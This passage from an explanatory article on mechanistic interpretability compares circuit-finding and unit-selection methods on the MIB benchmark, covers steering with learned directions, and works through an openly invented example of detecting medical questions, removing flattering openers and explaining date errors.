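| Task | Circuits of connections | Circuits of nodes | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
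| Science, easier questions | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science, harder questions | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Part of this advantage comes from how circuit size is measured. If a circuit includes a node, its size counts all of that node's outgoing connections, whether the circuit needs them or not. So the result shows that choosing connections gives smaller circuits by this measure, but not that those circuits are easier to understand.

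The scores also provide little information about very small circuits. The areas use a linear scale, so circuits with under 10% of the connections determine only about a tenth of the total. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards would still score below 0.02.

Measuring each connection's effect exactly didn't always give better results. On the John-and-Mary task (lower scores are better), exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, while the approximate method scored 0.02. The researchers also trained a small network to contain a known circuit. In that network, the best approximate method ranked a real connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 28% for exact patching. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of its poor performance. It also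 tests connections one at a time, so it can misjudge those that cancel or replace one another.

### Neurons, latents and directions on the same test

The other half of the benchmark compares units directly, using the swaps from causal abstraction.

One proposed variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the choices in one question are labelled A to D and the last is correct, while the choices in the source question are labelled W to Z and the second is correct. If we replace only the position with the one from the source question, the model should answer B, but if we replace the answer letter itself, it should answer X. A part of the network that holds both the position and the letter can't pass both tests.

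Mueller and colleagues tried five kinds of unit. For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, they trained a mask that selects which to swap. DAS builds new directions for each variable, and the simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted result, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Unit | Answer position, easier science questions (Gemma 2 2B) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | Carried digit in addition (Llama 3.1 8B) |
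|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS can be expected to rank first because it is the only method that fits its units to the variable. It is more surprising that SAE latents did no better than neurons overall and clearly worse on answer position. Someone who already knows which variable to look for seems to gain little from a ready-made SAE.

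This doesn't make neurons natural units, though. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in an activation vector, and most of the vectors here come from the residual stream, whose axes have no special status. Principal components did about as well on answer position. The mask may succeed mainly because it can choose from thousands of numbers, whichever axes we use. Repeating the test with randomly rotated axes would help settle this.

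We also can't learn much about units from the results for the carried digit. In 17 + 25, the model should carry a 1. If we replace that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Swapping the digit didn't reliably produce this change in Llama with any unit, and the scores for Gemma were no better than chance. The models may not carry digits at all, in which case no unit could isolate the carried digit. Or they may store the digit as something other than a direction. Some recurrent networks, for instance, encode information in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction.

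Researchers later entered new methods in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved the search for variables. This fits the idea that linear directions miss something, but these methods also need testing on untrained networks because of what Sutter and colleagues found about flexible mappings. For circuits, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped, so stability can be useful for more than comparing seeds.

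### Changing what a model does

Finding a variable and steering a model are different tasks. To steer a model, we add a direction to its activations, or remove one, so that its output mentions a concept more or less often. A simple way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If the average is (1, 1) without the concept and (3, 1) with it, the direction is (2, 0).

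AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares such methods. Mueller and colleagues report that on AxBench, directions learned from labelled examples, including simple differences between averages, steered models significantly better than SAE latents. Labelled examples also helped in the MIB results. These results don't count against SAEs when there are no labels or nobody knows which concept to label.

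Whether neurons or SAE latents work better varies between studies. Marks and colleagues tried to remove a bias from a model by ablating either neurons or latents, and ablating latents worked significantly better. In MIB, neurons matched or beat latents at representing a named variable. The studies differ in both tasks and aims, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reason for the different results.

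Small groups of neurons can still control specific behaviours, and testing them takes little compute and requires no dictionary. But a group may be part of a general mechanism, like Llama's addition neurons, or may affect little more than a single question, like most of the groups Yavuz found.

### One model, three goals

The following example and its figures are invented. A team runs a language model that answers questions from the public. They want to detect questions about medicine, stop the model from opening its replies with flattery, and find out why it gets some dates wrong.

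| | Detect medical questions | Remove flattery | Explain wrong dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A direction | Heads and MLPs, then directions in their outputs | SAE latents, then a subspace from DAS |
| Granularity | One direction in one layer | As fine as it takes to avoid side effects | Two dictionary sizes, then the smallest subspace that works |
| Test | Misses and false alarms on messages from a new source | Flattery on new prompts and accuracy on other tasks | Predicted results of swaps on new dates |
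| Stopping rule | 95% found, with false alarms on at most 0.1% of other messages | Flattery below 5%, with at most one point of accuracy lost | 90% of predictions right, and far fewer in an untrained copy |

For detection, the team labels some messages and subtracts the average activations of one class from those of the other to get a direction. The direction only has to correlate reliably with the label, so the team doesn't need to show that the model uses it. The team still has to test it on messages from a new source, in case it tracks the layout of the original ones.

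The limit on false alarms has to be strict because medical questions are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are medical and the detector finds 950 of them. If it also flags 1% of the rest, it produces 990 false alarms, so just over half of the flagged messages are not medical. At 0.1%, it produces only 99. If one direction can't meet the target in any layer, the team tries two directions, then four, and stops when doubling the number no longer helps.

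For flattery, the team begins with coarse parts because they are quick to test.

| Removed | Replies that open with flattery | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 80% |
| One MLP | 1% | 61% |
| Three heads | 4% | 77% |
| One direction in those heads' outputs | 4% | 80% |

Removing the MLP reduces flattery the most but badly damages the model. Removing the heads lowers accuracy by three points, which is still too much. Removing the direction meets both limits, so the team stops there, even though nobody has explained what the heads do. Before using this method, they check that removing a random direction from the same outputs doesn't have the same effect. They also compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning, which might work as well with less effort.

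The problem with dates needs a different approach because the team has no theory. Williams and colleagues recommend studying behaviour first, especially edge cases and patterns in the errors. The team asks thousands of questions and notices that the model gives 4 May instead of 5 May as the date ten days after 25 April. It makes the same mistake with other dates in April but not in June, which also has 30 days.

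One explanation is that the model represents April as having 31 days. Another is that it represents April's length correctly and then miscounts. The team trains SAEs of two sizes, with several seeds each, and looks for latents that affect these answers in every dictionary. If some of these latents are active on months with 31 days and on April, that favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it, since the model might not use those latents to count.

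The team therefore switches to subspaces as the unit, using DAS to look for one that holds the length of the month. They then copy its value from a question about June into the question about April. The answer should change from 4 May to 5 May if the first explanation is right, and stay at 4 May if the model already has the right length and miscounts later.

The researchers train the subspace on some of the months and keep the rest for the final test, so that the subspace can't pass by memorising which answer goes with which month. They also decide beforehand to stop after three failed theories and record the error as unexplained, because otherwise they could keep adding directions until something fitted.
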